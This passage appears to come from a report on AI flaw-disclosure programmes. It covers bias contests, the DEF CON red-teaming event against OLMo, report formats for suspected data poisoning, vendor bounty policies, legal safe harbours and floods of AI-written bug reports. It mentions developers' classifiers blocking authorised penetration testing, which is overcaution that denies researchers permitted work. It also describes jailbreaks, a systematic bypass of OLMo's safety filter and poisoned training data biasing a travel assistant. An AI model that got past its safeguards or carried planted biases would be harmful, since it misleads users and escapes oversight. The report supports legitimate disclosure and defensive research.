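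Even then, the card may be correct, because the 95% is an average across minority groups. If questions about left-handed people made up a tenth of the total and the model refused 95.6% of the rest, the average would still be 95%. The judges wanted to hear about such cases. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* advised entrants to break results down and look for groups that do substantially worse than the average.

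A failure rate of 10% is far below the 50% success rate that OpenAI requires for reports of hijacked agents, but it can still be a flaw here because the developer stated a lower failure rate.

### Twitter's image-cropping contest

Twitter ran an early contest for flaws of this kind in 2021. It had cropped photos to fit its timeline using a saliency model, which predicts where people will look first, and centred the crop on that point. Users complained in October 2020 that the model favoured some people over others. Twitter confirmed this in its own tests and in May 2021 began showing most photos on phones uncropped.

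That summer, Twitter (2021) invited outsiders to look for harms it had missed. It released the model and the cropping code, so entrants could test as many pictures as they liked on their own computers. The contest ran on HackerOne from July 30 to August 6, with four judges. Twitter kept it separate from its permanent security bounty, where bias reports would be closed as not applicable.

According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, the hardest part was writing a scoring system specific enough to compare entries but broad enough to cover very different harms. The number of points depended partly on the type of harm. Twitter emphasised representational harms, such as treating a group as less worthy of notice, because researchers had given them less attention. The judges graded each entrant's code and written argument for why the finding mattered.

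Tech Brew (2021) reported that the prizes totaled $7,000. Half went to the winner, according to DesignTAXI's *Twitter Pays User $3,500 For Showing Its AI Favors Slimmer People*. The winning entrant altered pictures of faces, partly with beauty filters, and found that the model tended to choose the slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned versions. This is a strong design because both versions show the same person, so other differences in the content of the photos can't explain the choice.

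The second-placed entry showed that the model rarely picked out people with white hair in group photos, and the third showed that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. Twitter gave two more prizes, one for showing that the model favoured emojis with lighter skin and the other for discovering that a simple border around a picture prevents the cropping.

Some patterns are harder to judge. The *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report* describes a test for class bias that used photos labelled with household income. The model favoured cheap rooms over expensive ones, but expensive objects over cheap ones. Twitter had never stated how the model should treat rooms or objects, so an engineer would not have known what result to aim for.

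Twitter concluded that the saliency model itself was biased and had often learned its biases from its training data, open-source recordings of people's eye movements. The company planned to use the scoring system in its internal risk reviews and encouraged others to adopt it. It did not announce a fix for the model because it was already giving up automatic cropping. The findings were therefore more useful to other companies that had trained models on the same recordings.

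AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* criticised the company for opening a relatively unimportant algorithm. Anyone could already test the cropping by posting pictures from a dummy account, while the algorithm that selects posts for the timeline remained closed. The timeline algorithm does matter more, but posting pictures one at a time is a slow way to measure how often a flaw occurs, and the released code let participants find several new patterns within a week.

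### Reporting against the model card

The DEF CON event gave entrants the standard of comparison that Twitter's contest lacked. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part over two days and submitted 200 reports. The organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. They wanted to find flaws and, according to Fortune (2024), to develop a procedure for writing and sharing reports about them.

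The rule came from Cattell and colleagues, who define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope the developer has set for the model. This is narrower than Longpre and colleagues' definition, which also covers violations of implicit policies. For the event, the organisers wrote a model card with deliberately unachievable claims and obvious gaps. A report earned the full reward if it convinced the judges to change the card. The judges considered whether the problem was significant, supported by the evidence and in conflict with the documentation.

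The judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, and played the part of the company. Volunteers helped entrants argue their cases, and entrants could appeal to the organisers. Cattell and colleagues had proposed an independent panel for appeals, because a company should not have the final word on a flaw that only it can verify.

Most entrants looked for jailbreaks, as hackers at DEF CON usually do, and typically submitted a single prompt that had worked once. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains that this was not enough because one failure reveals little about a model. If a model behaves properly 99% of the time, someone who keeps trying will find a failure after about 100 attempts on average.

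After half a day, the judges raised the full reward tenfold to $500 and added a $50 reward for a single prompt that violated the card. They paid more than 20 rewards, mostly for jailbreaks, and then stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks because entrants could mass-produce them. Google had worried about the same thing when it left jailbreaks out of its bounty.

The small reward kept people involved. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges rejected his single prompts, but he later demonstrated systematic ways to get past OLMo's safety filter. He earned $2,350, and McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

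Shea-Blymyer won the prize for the best single report by testing a use that the card did not mention. He asked OLMo for help with laws that don't exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation", and it summarised them confidently. Because the laws were fictitious, any summary was wrong, so he didn't have to check each answer against real law. He first sent eight prompts, each with a success rate, and the judges asked for 20. After he supplied them, the organisers added a warning about professional advice to the card.

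McGregor and colleagues do not say how many reports were accepted. But $7,400 would cover at most 14 rewards of $500, so at most 7% of the reports can have earned the full amount.

### Changing the model or changing the card

The legal-advice report also shows a weakness of the rule. When a model departs from its documentation, the easiest response is to change the documentation. OLMo gave the same legal advice after the event as before. Another Allen Institute document, which the entrants had not received, already contained a warning against using the model for legal advice.

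McGregor and colleagues argue that the new warning makes responsible users much less likely to repeat two known incidents in which lawyers filed court papers citing invented cases. They don't measure this effect, and the warning doesn't help a lawyer who never reads the card. A company could also limit such reports by claiming less about its system.

They suggest that developers list the uses they support and treat all others as at least partly unsupported, instead of claiming that a model is good for everything and adding exceptions after each failure. That would give researchers definite claims to test, though it would not stop anyone from using the model for something else.

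Some reports did point to a technical fault. OLMo ran with a separate filter, WildGuard, that checked for harmful requests and answers. While processing reports, the staff discovered that they had connected the two more permissively than intended. When WildGuard flagged a request or answer, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a fixed refusal. OLMo could still answer the harmful request, which made jailbreaks easier. McGregor and colleagues therefore advise developers to document the complete product, since its safety depends on how its parts work together.

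### What slowed the judges down

Every report was a small scientific argument, and the judges compared reading one to peer review. They sent most reports back after quick initial checks, usually because the entrant had shown one example of a known kind of failure.

The organisers planned the event in three months and used four separate pieces of software. None let entrants label each output as safe or unsafe, which McGregor and colleagues consider the most valuable feature to add. The automatic scoring tools caused more confusion than benefit.

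The software recorded every prompt and answer, so entrants could not submit only the failures. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments did not match the data. A company that runs a permanent bounty could get similar protection by asking researchers to use a registered test account and checking their claims against the account's logs.

The judges' expertise was also limited. They could consult legal experts, but they had trouble grading answers in Japanese and Korean, and on the second day they accepted only English. That was practical for a weekend, but a model may well be weakest in the languages its developer can't check. McGregor and colleagues think a company that can't judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it. They also recommend publishing examples of successful reports and tracking which researchers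 submit reliable ones.

### What a structured report contains

At DEF CON, entrants could ask the judges in person what was missing from a report, but people reporting online have to learn this from the form. FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues designed, begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether child sexual abuse material is involved. If the last answer is yes, the reporter gets directions to the proper authorities and can't continue, because possessing the evidence may be illegal.

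The reporter's answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are required: an identifier for the reporter, the affected system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Reporters can fill in up to 30 fields, including steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical measurements, the people affected, supporting files and whether the flaw is already public. The reporting system then produces a file that other organisations' software can read.

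Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and found little agreement between them. The shortest form had seven fields and the longest had 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Only two asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or planned to, information that recipients consider critical for setting priorities.

A researcher who finds a flaw affecting a dozen organisations might need a day or more to fill in all their forms, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). The FLARE-AI system is meant to send one report to all of them. When it launched on July 1, 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It can send a report to CERT/CC, whose staff review it and can arrange disclosure with every affected company (Carnegie Mellon University, *CMU Researchers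 Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*). Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether the system leads to more reports or faster triage.

For flaws that are patterns, the form usefully asks about the severity of harm to an individual and to society separately, because experts pointed out that subtle misinformation may hardly matter to one person but matter a great deal across millions. However, statistical measurements are optional, so a researcher could report that a model insults left-handed people without stating how many questions she asked. A simple remedy would be to require the number of attempts and failures whenever someone reports a rate.

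### Would the format suit suspected poisoning?

Poisoned training data may reveal itself only as a shift in a model's answers on one subject, as with the invented hotel chain whose planted pages biased a travel assistant's answers about Lisbon. A report in FLARE-AI's style, with a few additions, might contain the following:

| Part of the report | What the researcher writes |
|---|---|
| System | Model, version, means of access and her location |
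| Expected behaviour | No documented rate; the previous version recommended the chain in 10 of 200 answers |
| Observed behaviour | The current version recommends it in 40 of 200 answers |
| Method | All the questions and answers, how she chose the questions, and every other city and chain she tested |
| Harm | Slight for one traveller, larger across all of them |
| Cause | Unknown; she attaches the planted pages as a possible source |

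Chance would almost never produce a gap this large, so the table is good evidence that something changed. It is only weak evidence of an attack, because the chain may have opened new hotels or the developer may have changed how it selects web pages. Twitter's saliency model learned its biases from training data without any tampering.

Longpre and colleagues classify data poisoning as a security vulnerability, and FLARE-AI can convert such reports for CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. But some of the experts they consulted objected to including a field in the report for the factors responsible for a flaw, because an outsider often can't know whether training data caused it. Researchers who suspect poisoning should be able to leave the cause unspecified and let the developer search its training data.

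No developer publishes how often its assistant should recommend each hotel chain, so judges applying a rule like OLMo's would also have no documented rate to compare against. The previous version of the assistant is a reasonable substitute if it is still available and predates the poisoning. A researcher looking for shifts also has to allow for the number of comparisons she makes. If she compares 1,000 topics and accepts a 5% risk of error on each, she can expect about 50 false alarms. She will almost certainly miss a backdoor if she asks only ordinary questions, however many she asks.

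Many people might each notice one odd answer without anyone running a test. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for pooling individual reports. It raises an alarm when a group's share of the complaints exceeds its share of all users by a chosen factor. The method updates after every report and corrects for the number of groups it monitors.

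They applied it to American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Of 29 groups defined by age and sex, the method flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the test and the threshold. The analysis was retrospective, and the team already knew which side effect to look for.

Suppose Lisbon accounts for 2% of questions to the travel assistant but 10% of complaints about biased advice, five times its share of questions. People who ask about Lisbon might complain more readily. If they are at most twice as likely as the average user to report a biased answer, the rate of biased answers about Lisbon is still at least 2.5 times the average (5 ÷ 2).

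The calculation requires the share of questions about each city, which only the company knows. It also requires victims to notice, and a traveller who is recommended a decent hotel has no reason to complain. Pooling complaints would work better for the poisoned email assistant that deletes a bank's fraud warnings, because some victims eventually lose money and ask why. The developers and incident databases that receive the complaints would have to collect them, because FLARE-AI deliberately stores no reports centrally.

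Bounties normally go to the first person to prove a flaw, so they are hard to apply to pooled complaints, where no single complaint proves anything. A company could publish the subjects that attract unusually many complaints and pay a modest reward, like the $50 at DEF CON, to the first researcher who confirms a shift in the model's outputs with a controlled test. It could pay the rest of the bounty if it then found tampered material in its training data.

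## What 264 AI vendors accept, and how far researchers are protected

A researcher who can show that a model's answers have shifted still needs a company that will accept the report and some assurance that it won't sue her or close her account over the tests. Most of the programmes described so far belong to a few large developers. For a paper at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Piao and colleagues studied the wider industry by collecting the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products.

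### How the study counted policies

The team took its companies from product lists by the market-research firm Gartner, covering nine categories that included model providers, coding assistants and data-science platforms. It excluded businesses that only put a chatbot on their website. For each company, the team looked in the standard file where websites list security contacts, searched the main bounty platforms and the web, and then checked the company's own site.

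Piao and colleagues found that 40% of the companies ran a paid bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy without payment and 8% gave only a contact address. The team could find no channel for the other 96 companies, or 36%, though some may have one that outside researchers would also struggle to find. Data-science platforms did worst, with no channel found for 68% of them, compared with 8% of model providers.

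Only 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws. The team broke the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two members independently sorted the same 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). One of them then sorted the rest alone. The data end in August 2025, before Google opened its separate AI programme and OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty.

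Nine companies, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and the travel company Skyscanner, are the most welcoming. They explain which AI flaws they want reported and often provide testing guides. Another 29 only list AI products or flaws within their ordinary policies, and eight, including OpenAI at the time, sent AI reports to a separate channel that paid nothing. Seven refused AI reports, and 115 had a reporting channel but said nothing about AI. The first four groups add up to 53 companies that mentioned AI, not 48, so the study's smaller counts are best treated as approximate.

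A company whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still accept a report about one. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, doesn't mention them in its policy but has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code. HackerOne and Bugcrowd have also added AI categories to their submission forms, even for clients whose policies don't mention AI. Researchers can't know beforehand whether such a report will earn anything.

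### Few policies name data poisoning

The table gives the number of times the policies placed some of the main kinds of flaw in or out of scope.

| Flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model theft | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) | 1 | 6 |

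Only seven of the 264 companies, less than 3%, have policies that mention data poisoning, and six of those accept reports of it. Twice as many mention prompt injection. Acceptance can also come with strict conditions, such as Google's 2023 clause about victims' accounts. Google's newer rules no longer seem to mention training data, so the number of companies that accept data-poisoning reports may have fallen since.

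Companies generally accept a flaw if they can describe it as a breach of somebody's data, permissions or property. They are much less willing to pay for reports about a model's output. This may also explain why they so often accept reports of model theft, since the stolen property is their own.

Policies have often lagged far behind research. Academics published the first model-theft attack in 2016, but no vendor accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The earliest mention of AI in any of the policies was an exclusion that Tripadvisor added in December 2018. The study says that Asana, a software company, began accepting reports of prompt injection in 2020. That date is doubtful, because the paper gives the month as March in one place and June in another, and prompt injection was not widely discussed until after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

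### Reasons for saying no, and rewards for saying yes

The most common reason for excluding an AI flaw, which eight companies gave, was too little demonstrable impact. Amazon, for instance, sees "no clear application security impact" in hallucinations. Seven companies said the supposed flaw was expected model behavior. Five objected to flaws they could not reproduce, four considered the risk low, and two, including OpenAI, said they could not fix such flaws directly.

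Piao and colleagues defend some of these exclusions by comparing chatbots to spell-checkers. Nobody expects a spell-checker's maker to stop it from correcting the grammar of an abusive letter, so they see the demand that chatbots refuse such work as a new expectation about preventing harm, not an old one about security. The comparison works for a fraudster who wants polite business letters, but it fits poisoning poorly because someone has tampered with the product. The objection about impact is the one most likely to defeat a poisoning report, because outsiders can seldom show what tampered data did to a finished model.

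Of 33 bounties with public prices for AI reports, 20 used the same scale as for ordinary flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, often because the companies regarded their AI products as core assets, and four paid less. No company offered more for an AI flaw than for its most serious ordinary one. The complaint that safety findings earn less than security findings therefore applies more to OpenAI than to this group, though most of the flaws these 33 programmes accept are probably security flaws.

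Many AI products run on another company's model. A researcher who finds a flaw in a travel assistant may not know whose model it uses, and the assistant's owner may be unable to fix the flaw. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies using another developer's model either forward reports to that developer or name the developer and link to its policy.

### The mismatch with public incidents

To see whether policies cover the problems that occur in practice, the team used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that relies heavily on press coverage. About 320 of its incidents up to December 2024 involved companies whose policies mentioned AI. Content problems made up 41% of these incidents, with discrimination and toxic content at 26% and misinformation at 15%. Only 5% of the companies in the study accepted reports of such problems. Privacy breaches, which policies usually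 cover, made up 11% of the incidents.

These figures are poor evidence that bounties have the wrong priorities. The press readily reports a chatbot's offensive answers, but a company may fix a security flaw quietly and an attacker may never be caught. Successful data poisoning is especially unlikely to appear in the database, because it works best when nobody notices. Bounties also aim to remove flaws before they cause incidents, so if they succeed, the flaws they cover should be rare in the database. The counts also aren't adjusted for a product's popularity, and OpenAI accounted for about a fifth of company mentions.

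The mismatch does show that companies need a way to hear about content problems. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies track these problems through separate safety channels and share data that would let outsiders study the harm. They don't argue for putting the problems in scope. Their approach is sensible for patterns that no single report can prove.

### What a researcher risks by testing a model

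*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) describes the risks researchers face under American law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. An AI developer could use it against someone who makes a model behave in ways the developer never intended, though how the law applies to hostile prompts is complicated. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who bypass technical measures that protect copyrighted work. Serious violations of either law can be crimes.

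The threat of such a case can matter even if nobody wins one. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI sought to have the case dismissed, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, warned users whose copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

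A more ordinary risk comes from terms of service, which at most leading developers prohibited jailbreaking and producing harmful content, with no clear exception for research. Researchers who break the terms can lose their accounts without explanation or appeal, along with any other work that depends on them. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its images plagiarised films and other work. He lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and the company blocked email addresses and credit cards, which made it hard to open new accounts.

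According to the paper, such risks lead researchers to choose milder topics, delay their work or share findings only with close contacts. The evidence comes from informal discussions among the paper's writers and their colleagues, most of whom had gone ahead with their research, so it can't be used to estimate how many others gave up. The paper also withholds the details of most suspensions to protect the people involved. Researchers do risk losing their accounts, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

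A researcher who downloads an open model's weights avoids some of this, because she has no account to lose. But testing an open model doesn't show her what is in a closed one.

### The case for a safe harbour

The paper proposed two promises for developers to make. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who tested its models in good faith and followed its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised, waive conflicting terms of service and speak up for the researcher if somebody else sued her. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise her account, offer a transparent appeal and restore the account if it had penalised her by mistake. In return, the researcher would report flaws promptly, keep the details secret for an agreed period (usually 90 days) and stop testing if she came across other people's private data.

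Longpre and colleagues argue that attackers could not get the legal protection just by claiming to be researchers, because it depends on what they did. A court can check afterwards whether someone reported the flaw, kept it confidential and avoided harm. An attacker who sold a jailbreak would fail that test and face the same penalties as before.

This is convincing for lawsuits but less so for account suspensions. A court can wait for the facts, but a developer has to decide within minutes whether to cut off someone who keeps asking about pathogens. The paper acknowledges that the main difficulty is telling researchers from people who intend harm, and suggests two ways round it. Universities or non-profit organisations could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility if those researchers misuse their access. Meta has already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for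 research on its social-media data. Alternatively, the developer could suspend accounts first and hear appeals afterwards.

An appeals process gives an attacker little if the account stays closed until someone reviews the appeal, but an honest researcher may lose weeks waiting. Advance approval avoids that wait but excludes people without the right connections, which undermines a bounty's main advantage, that anyone can take part. A company could reasonably use both, with approval for the most dangerous subjects and appeals for everything else.

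A company can give up its own right to sue researchers, but it can't prevent a prosecution. In some places it is illegal to generate certain images, even as a test. In 2022 the US Justice Department said that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, and the paper recommended that governments give similar guidance for AI.

In June 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre) made the argument to policymakers, noting that Congress encouraged protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which Longpre also led, called for legal protection, standard report forms and a way to pass reports to every affected company. FLARE-AI is an attempt to build the forms and the system for passing on reports.

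### What companies have granted

Before the 2024 paper was published, OpenAI responded to a draft by extending its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. Other developers moved more slowly, and Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

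In Piao and colleagues' sample, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI included a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. That makes roughly 54 companies, or a fifth of all 264. The clauses vary in strength. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic each reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a researcher could follow every rule and still lose protection.

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced standard terms that its clients can adopt for AI research. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the Justice Department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The table compares the 2024 proposal with the new terms, which combine HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* and its accompanying guidance.

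| | 2024 proposal | HackerOne's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit by the company | None if the researcher follows the disclosure policy | None for good-faith research reported while the programme is active |
| Terms of service | Waived for the research | Limited exemption |
| Lawsuit by someone else | Company makes the researcher's good faith known | The same, if she asks and the company has the information |
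| Account suspension | Reasonable efforts to avoid it, an appeal and reinstatement | No specific promise |
| Who judges good faith | Not the company alone | Both sides should agree or look to common practice |

The main weakness of HackerOne's statement is that it contains no promise about accounts. An exemption from the terms of service removes the usual justification for a ban, but an automatic system may still impose one, and the statement offers no appeal. The condition that research be "reported to us" also leaves some doubt about whether a researcher who tests a model, finds nothing and reports nothing is protected. The guidance doesn't remove that doubt, because it too covers research "ethically disclosed to an organization".

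The statement also lists "withholding findings unless payment is provided" as possible bad faith, so a researcher who wants to know the bounty for a jailbreak before describing it could lose her protection.

Companies have to opt in to these AI terms, while HackerOne applies its older safe harbour for ordinary security research to new programmes by default. Adopting the AI terms doesn't widen a programme's scope, so a jailbreak can be legal to test and still earn nothing. Legal protection alone is still better than neither protection nor payment, and a company that fears receiving many worthless claims can offer it without paying for jailbreaks.

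Safe harbours give less protection to people who study poisoning, because a company can authorise tests only on systems it owns or controls, and research on training data often involves several owners. For example, when Lasso created an empty repository in Meta's account on Hugging Face, a safe harbour from Hugging Face would not have stopped Meta from suing. GitHub's bounty terms partly address this problem. Before GitHub shares any details from a report with an affected third party, it notifies the researcher and gets the third party to commit to not taking legal action against the researcher. Dataset hosts could easily adopt the same clause.

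Some evaluators have written their own disclosure rules. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* from Transluce, which tests AI systems, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability must be reproducible, widely agreed to be undesirable and dangerous in the near term, and have a feasible technical fix. This category includes the most severe safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks, but most problems with a model's behaviour count as behavioural flaws. Transluce tells developers about security vulnerabilities before it publishes. The policy is partly meant to preserve Transluce's freedom to publish, which a company's bounty terms may restrict.

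### What governments ask for

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. One commitment was to set up bounties, contests or prizes for the responsible disclosure of weaknesses, such as unsafe behaviour, or to include AI systems in existing bounties. Google and Microsoft both announced AI rewards that October. Three of the nine most welcoming companies in Piao and colleagues' study cite these commitments or similar international ones. But a company could meet the bounty commitment by adding its chatbot to an ordinary security bounty, even one that excluded jailbreaks and poisoning.

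The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further for the most capable models. It lists bug bounties and anonymous reporting channels among the ways a developer can monitor a model after release. Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. Banning an evaluator is a form of technical retaliation, so the promise covers bans, which HackerOne's terms do not. It is unclear whether a bounty hunter with an ordinary account would count as an evaluator.

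The AI Act is mostly about what companies must tell the authorities. Longpre and colleagues, in their work on FLARE-AI, cite Article 73 as an example of governments starting to require incident reports. A duty to report serious incidents gives developers some reason to listen to outsiders, who may notice an incident first, but the duty applies only after something has gone wrong.

By contrast, the main commitments in the accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 concern people whom the companies employ or hire. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord has four layers of oversight and that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. External auditors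 resemble an invited red team more than a bounty, and they don't replace a channel that any outside researcher can use.

American states have begun to pass binding AI laws. Disclose.io, a project that promotes safe harbours, reviewed ten state bills in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. These laws require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks and report incidents, and they create no new offences for researchers. But none of the ten bills protects a researcher who uses an advanced model to test a system with its owner's permission.

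Disclose.io worries that developers will refuse more of these researchers' requests as a result. A Michigan bill would require developers to plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", whether or not the target's owner agreed to the test. The bill covers disasters with more than 100 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, which no authorised test would approach. Disclose.io argues that developers will still restrict any ability that could in theory lead to such a disaster. It presents this as an inference, and developers were already refusing hacking requests before the bills existed. Claude Fable 5's classifiers, for instance, block penetration testing.

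Connecticut's law is the most careful on this point. It defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that damages data or a system, so a test done with the owner's permission is not an attack. The definition limits what developers have to plan for, but it doesn't stop them from treating the test as misuse and closing the researcher's account.

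## AI-written reports and the cost of running a bounty in 2026

A company that promises not to sue researchers still has to read their reports and work out which ones describe real flaws. Writing a convincing report used to take skill and time, which discouraged most people who had found nothing. AI models have removed most of that effort and also made real flaws easier to find, so companies now receive more false reports and more true ones.

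Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an example from the security vendor Contrast Security. An AI scan of one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in engineers' time. Each finding cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost $36 to check. A vendor has reason to pick a striking example, but even at a tenth of that ratio, one person with a small budget could overwhelm a team.

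### curl stops paying

Stenberg leads curl, free data-transfer software with perhaps 30 billion installations. Its bounty opened in 2019, and the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund for open-source projects, covered the rewards for many years. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg credits the programme with 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, for which researchers received over $100,000.

In most years, slightly more than 15% of reports to curl described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, and some reports cited functions that did not exist or crashes that never happened. The project was then receiving three or four reports a week, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Three or four people each spent half an hour to three hours on every report. With one valid report in twenty, that comes to 30 to 240 hours of work per confirmed vulnerability.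 Some of the team have only about three hours a week for curl.

The company in the earlier invented example could have afforded curl's rate of about 20 invalid reports for each valid one, since it broke even at 233. But a company can hire reviewers, while curl relied on a team of seven, most of them part-time.

Stenberg ended the payments on January 31, 2026, to remove the incentive to invent flaws. Reports dropped off in February, but from March they arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, according to his *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). This time 15% to 16% were real vulnerabilities, and many of the others described genuine bugs that had no effect on security. About ten reports arrived each day for several days in October, according to his newsletter *Daniel's week* (October 24, 2026). Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that people had used AI for every recent report, but that invented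 flaws had practically disappeared.

AI models also improved during those months, so the end of payments may not be the only reason for the better quality. Payments also don't fully explain the flood of 2025, because HackerOne's figures showed no meaningful increase at Ruby, Node and Rails, which paid bounties too.

It is clearer that people kept reporting real flaws without pay. By October 9, curl had a record 24 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for a single release (count from Stenberg's newsletter of that date). One was rated high severity, a rating curl had given only twice since 2021. A disclosure policy without rewards now brings in plenty of findings for software as famous as curl. Some come from security companies that want to advertise their tools, and those companies have less reason to examine little-known software.

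The number of accurate reports remained a problem. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that from October 26 researchers should report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, so that more people could help assess and fix them. Over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. He concedes that the change gives attackers slightly longer to exploit these flaws, but says the project has to act to survive.

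### Google freezes one bounty and GitHub splits another

On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions and said the "vast majority" were invalid, but gave no counts, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). In March, Google had started requiring stronger proof for some reports and dropped some of the lowest rewards. Keverenge writes that some reports at that time contained invented explanations, while others described real mistakes in code that never runs.

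An "invalid" report can accurately describe a harmless bug, which may explain why Google's account seems to contradict Stenberg's. In November 2026 OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) counts five vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three reports that did not describe bugs and one that was completely wrong. So 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Google may also attract weaker claims than curl because it pays rewards and curl does not. Computing reported that submissions to Bugcrowd, a bounty platform whose clients often pay, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and that most were false or of low quality.

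Google's freeze is fairly narrow. Poireault (2026) explains in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that the open-source bounty still accepts reports about the software supply chain, and that flaws closely linked to AI products belong in Google's separate AI programme. Google plans an update in early 2027 and meanwhile recommends its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements.

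Google can also find many flaws without outside researchers. One of its AI agents has discovered more than 500 cross-site scripting flaws in the company's own web applications. These flaws let attackers run code in other people's browsers. When Google cut some Chrome rewards, it still kept a maximum of $250,000 for a complete Chrome exploit and expected its total bounty payments to exceed the $17.1 million it paid in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. It seems to be spending less on findings that a model can produce cheaply and more on difficult ones.

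GitHub (2026) kept its bounty open but split it in two on July 27:

| Severity | Public bounty | Invitation-only bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub's public bug bounty rewards fell by at least half at every severity level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). GitHub explained that its queue of reports was growing, but didn't say how many it had received or what share it found valid. Researchers qualify for the invitation-only bounty with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low.

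The gap between the two scales gives newcomers a reason to delay reporting some flaws. Suppose a researcher finds one critical flaw and two of high severity. If she reports all three at once, she earns $20,000. If she reports the critical flaw, waits for her invitation and then reports the others, she earns $50,000. Waiting is worthwhile unless she thinks there is more than a 75% chance that somebody else will report the other two first. While she waits, GitHub's users remain exposed. GitHub could remove the incentive by paying the higher rate for any other flaws a researcher reported shortly before she qualified.

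### OpenAI raises its rewards

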